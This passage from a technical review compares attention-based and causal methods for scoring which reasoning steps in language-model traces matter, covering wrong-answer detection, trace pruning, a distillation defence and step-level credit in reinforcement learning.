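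Zhao and colleagues tested a causal score by removing reasoning steps. A step's score is the average size of the two effects they measured, one with the earlier steps intact and one with them altered. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones, so the score helps predict which removals do harm. They compared it only with prompts for shorter answers and a text-compression model, so the test doesn't show whether an attention score would have done as well.

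### Detecting wrong answers

Several systems use attention scores for a practical purpose, and their results test the scores indirectly. The best evidence in favour of attention comes from Fang and colleagues, who look for wrong answers. They found that a detector works better when it doesn't see the whole trace, and they used attention from the last token of the answer to choose which steps to keep. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with one of their detectors (50 is chance):

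| Steps kept | TruthfulQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.4 | 81.1 |
| The 30% with the most attention | 85.0 | 83.6 |
| The 30% with the least attention | 57.2 | 52.8 |
| The last 30% of the trace | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| The first 30% of the trace | 68.4 | 65.7 |

On TruthfulQA, randomly selected steps scored 74.6. Selecting steps by attention therefore works better than selecting them at random or by position, comparisons that many tests of attention scores omit. Attention identifies steps that help the detector, not just steps near the end.

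However, the steps that help a detector may not be the ones that influenced the answer. Fang and colleagues also measured how much the model's internal representation of the answer changed when they removed steps, which is closer to a causal test. On TruthfulQA, the representation's similarity to the original was 0.87 when they kept the high-attention steps and 0.43 when they kept the low-attention steps. Part of this difference is probably built in, as with AttriCoT's first point, because the model computes the last token's representation from the tokens it attends to, so removing high-attention steps is bound to change it.

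Fang and colleagues also tested a causal baseline, SPIRIT, an earlier method for shortening traces that removes a step and measures how much less predictable the text becomes. The other alternatives to attention were three existing selection methods and a language model acting as judge. On TruthfulQA, with the same detector, these five alternatives scored between 74.8 and 87.3. Attention alone scored 85.0, and the network that Fang and colleagues trained on attention scores reached 86.4. Attention did better than most of the alternatives, but at least one scored higher than both attention alone and the trained network.

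They also checked whether the model could still solve problems from a filtered trace. After their network removed about 70% of each trace, accuracy on MATH was 80.0%, compared with 81.4% for the full traces. The model may have copied the answer from the remaining steps, since traces often repeat it. If a trace states the answer seven times, a random selection of 30% of the steps has a 92% chance of keeping at least one of those statements. Testing a random selection would have shown how much of the accuracy came from choosing the right steps.

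### Altering traces and choosing where to branch

Hartman and colleagues use receiver-head scores to choose up to 30 sentences to remove from each trace before releasing it. They do this to make the traces less useful for distillation, which means training a smaller model, the student, on a larger model's output. In a test with one large model and one student (a 3-billion-parameter Llama model), removing the chosen sentences lowered the student's accuracy substantially more than removing random ones.

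The result provides little evidence about attention, because the method sorts sentences by type before using their scores. It removes uncertainty-management sentences first, then planning, then self-checking. The average trace in *Thought Anchors* has about 20 uncertainty-management sentences. If the method removed 10 sentences from a trace like that, all 10 would be of that type, and the scores would only determine which ones. A fairer baseline would remove random sentences of the same types.

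The effect was also inconsistent. Removing the sentences did not lower students' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and on MATH it made no meaningful difference to the smallest Llama student, perhaps because that student's accuracy was already very low. Hartman and colleagues compared their method with another defence against distillation, but not with removing the sentences that a causal score ranks highest. Even a clear effect would show only that the sentences are useful for teaching a student, not that the original model relied on them.

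*Attention as a Compass* (2025) uses attention in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers. The method uses attention to help choose steps, then has the model write several continuations from each so that training explores more alternatives. The paper reports better performance and efficiency on mathematics problems. But the method also adapts its sampling to each problem's difficulty, so the overall results are only indirect evidence that attention scores identify the steps that matter.

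The branches could provide a better test, because each set of continuations is a small resampling experiment. Researchers could check whether answers vary more after high-attention steps than after random ones. If answers do vary more, attention would be useful for choosing where to run rollouts, even if it couldn't replace them.

### Attention against interventional step credit

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, compare an attention score with a causal one on the same tasks. Their attention score is the one from *ATTNPO* (2026), a method for training models to write shorter traces. Their own score, interventional step credit, changes the model instead of the text:

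1. Cut the trace just before a step and ask the model for an answer.
2. Train a copy of the model briefly so that it becomes less likely to write that step at that point, while its behaviour on other traces stays about the same.
3. Measure the average log probability that the original and the altered model give to the answer from the first stage.
4. Take the size of the difference as the step's credit.

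If the average log probability falls from -0.2 to -0.9, the step gets a credit of 0.7. Li and colleagues chose this design because it has no later text, which avoids both redundancy in later steps and recovery in rewritten ones.

A weakness of the design is that the score concerns the answer the model would give before writing the step. In the base-16 trace, an answer forced just before sentence 13 would probably be 20, which is wrong. The credit for sentence 13 would then measure a change in confidence in 20, not the sentence's role in reaching 19. Training a model not to write something could also damage its general performance. Li and colleagues checked for this with 25 unrelated problems and found similar accuracy after suppressing high-credit and low-credit steps, so general damage is unlikely to explain the differences between the two.

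The researchers compared the scores on 50 correct traces from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by removing a growing share of the lowest-ranked steps. They always masked the step that stated the final answer, so the model couldn't copy it. Accuracy generally stayed higher when they ranked steps by interventional step credit than by attention, especially when they removed a large share of the steps. Step credit also did better than step entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was while writing a step.

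This is reasonable evidence that the causal score is better at identifying dispensable steps. It doesn't show which score is better at identifying the most important steps, which matter most for debugging. The sample is also small. If the model answers once per trace, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, although the comparison between scores is more precise than that because they use the same traces. Without a comparison with removing steps in random order, it is hard to tell whether attention scores are useful but less accurate than the causal score, or little better than chance.

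Li and colleagues also used the credit in reinforcement learning. Normally, every step in a trace gets the same reward or penalty. Their method gives low-credit steps less of the reward for a good trace, and spares high-credit steps the penalty when a correct trace is too long. The table gives averages over six sets of mathematics problems, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

| Training | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
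|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 54.5% | 7,754 | 69.4% | 6,557 |
| Length penalty, no step scores | 62.2% | 4,046 | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| Attention (*ATTNPO*) | 61.8% | 3,114 | 73.1% | 2,922 |
| Interventional step credit | 62.9% | 3,319 | 73.9% | 2,491 |

Training the larger model with interventional step credit gave slightly higher accuracy and 15% shorter traces than training it with attention. For the smaller model, accuracy was 1.1 points higher with interventional step credit, but the traces were 7% longer. The smaller model scored almost the same with both methods on a measure that combines accuracy and length, at 1.11 with interventional step credit and 1.10 with attention.

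Both step scores led to much shorter traces than the length penalty alone, but random labels for the steps might have shortened them too. The two methods also differ in more than their scores. Computing interventional step credit during training would take too long, so Li and colleagues trained another model to predict it. The choice of score therefore explains only part of the difference in results.

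In a smaller training run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues replaced their intervention with a simpler perturbation of the steps. The combined measure fell from 0.90 to 0.80, mostly because the traces were longer. This gap between two causal scores is larger than the gap between attention and interventional step credit for the same model. The comparison is rough because the training settings differ, but the choice of intervention may matter at least as much as the decision to intervene rather than use attention.
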